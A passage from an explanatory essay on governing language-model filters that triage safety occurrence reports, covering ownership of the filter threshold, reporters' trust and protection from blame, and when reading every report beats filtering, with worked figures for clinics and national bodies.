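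The supplier may share responsibility. If its tests used only long reports, it should have told the airline that performance on two-line notes was unknown. The airline could also have tested the model on its own notes.

A named owner needs the authority and resources to act. Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026), a discussion paper based on a forum of about 240 aviation professionals, recommends assigning ownership before a system goes live. It lists separate responsibilities for model performance, data quality, human review, escalation and corrective action. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes a similar division for developers of general-purpose AI models, with separate responsibilities for owning a risk, overseeing it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance.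 In triage, this suggests that the person who chose the threshold should not also draw the sample that tests it.

### Reporters' trust and protection from blame

A filter can also lead staff to report fewer hazards if they come to believe that nobody reads their reports. In the running example, if staff report half of all serious events, the model flags 45% of all serious events. If the reporting rate fell to 45%, even a perfect model would only match that result. How much a filter affects reporting is uncertain, so an organisation should track the number of reports per employee before and after it introduces one.

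Staff who think only alarming reports reach a person may exaggerate the problems they report, much as employees did at the Ontario nuclear stations. Others may stop reporting small problems, which are often the only warning of larger ones.

Staff may also fear being punished for what they report. EU Regulation 376/2014 generally prohibits employers from penalising staff because of what an occurrence report contains, with exceptions for wilful misconduct and severe disregard of an obvious risk. Language models make this protection harder to uphold, because a manager could ask one to search years of reports for everyone who had ever used an uncalibrated tool. The Flight Safety Foundation recommends explaining acceptable uses of AI to staff before deployment and preventing the use of its outputs for inappropriate discipline. Access controls and search logs would make it easier to verify that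 managers do not misuse the outputs in this way.

Reporters can also help correct the filter if the organisation tells them when the model has set their report aside and lets them ask for a person to read it. If reporters challenged 5% of the 8,000 reports set aside under the worked policy, staff would have about 400 more to read each year. The mechanic might not have realised that the wrench mattered, but a nurse who knew that the fridge was still in use probably would have asked for a review. Staff should count the hazards found this way separately from those in the random sample.

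The person responsible for the threshold needs some protection. If any missed hazard could end their career, the safest choice for them would be to flag everything or avoid looking for misses. But an organisation should not protect someone who hides results or ignores a sample showing that recall has fallen.

### Reading every report or owning a filter

When a person reads every report, each reporter gets human attention and someone can explain how each report was handled. Nobody has to rely on a recall estimate with a wide margin of error. A specialist may also connect related reports, such as the two notes about neighbouring gas detectors.

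However, a reader can open a report without recognising the hazard in it. Reading 10,000 reports a year at 10 minutes each takes about 1,670 hours, roughly one full-time job. If the organisation pays for only half of that, the reader has five minutes per report and will probably skim. The manager who set the budget has then accepted more missed hazards without measuring how many, but the reader is the person named as responsible for each one. Elish warns about this arrangement, which can occur without any AI.

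Using a filter means accepting in advance that some serious reports will go unread. This may seem worse than overlooking a hazard while trying to read every report, but a manager who gives readers too little time does much the same. If the filter's miss rate has been measured, its owner at least has a figure that others can challenge. For the people harmed by a missed hazard, the measured filter is better only if it misses fewer hazards or the organisation uses the saved time to prevent harm elsewhere.

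Small organisations should usually read every report, because filtering with a model would save them little time and nobody could responsibly vouch for the filter. A clinic with 500 reports a year can read them all in about 83 hours. If five of those reports are serious, the clinic would take about six years to collect the 29 serious reports needed to show that recall is at least 90%, and the model would have to flag all 29.

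A national body has a stronger case for filtering. Reading the 829,300 events recorded in England in one quarter at 10 minutes each would take about 138,000 hours, which would occupy more than 300 full-time readers for the quarter. A national body also receives enough serious reports to measure recall for many kinds of hazard. Local staff can still read their own reports, so they may catch hazards that the national filter misses.

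For organisations between these extremes, a filter is defensible if specialists cannot read every report carefully and the six conditions hold. An organisation should keep reading every report until someone has measured recall and someone has the power to change the threshold. If a well-run filter misses a hazard and an accident follows, the accident alone does not prove that the filter's owner was at fault, because the organisation had accepted that some misses would occur. Investigators should examine whether the owner had good evidence for the threshold, acted on the samples, and told senior managers when there were too few staff to do the job safely.
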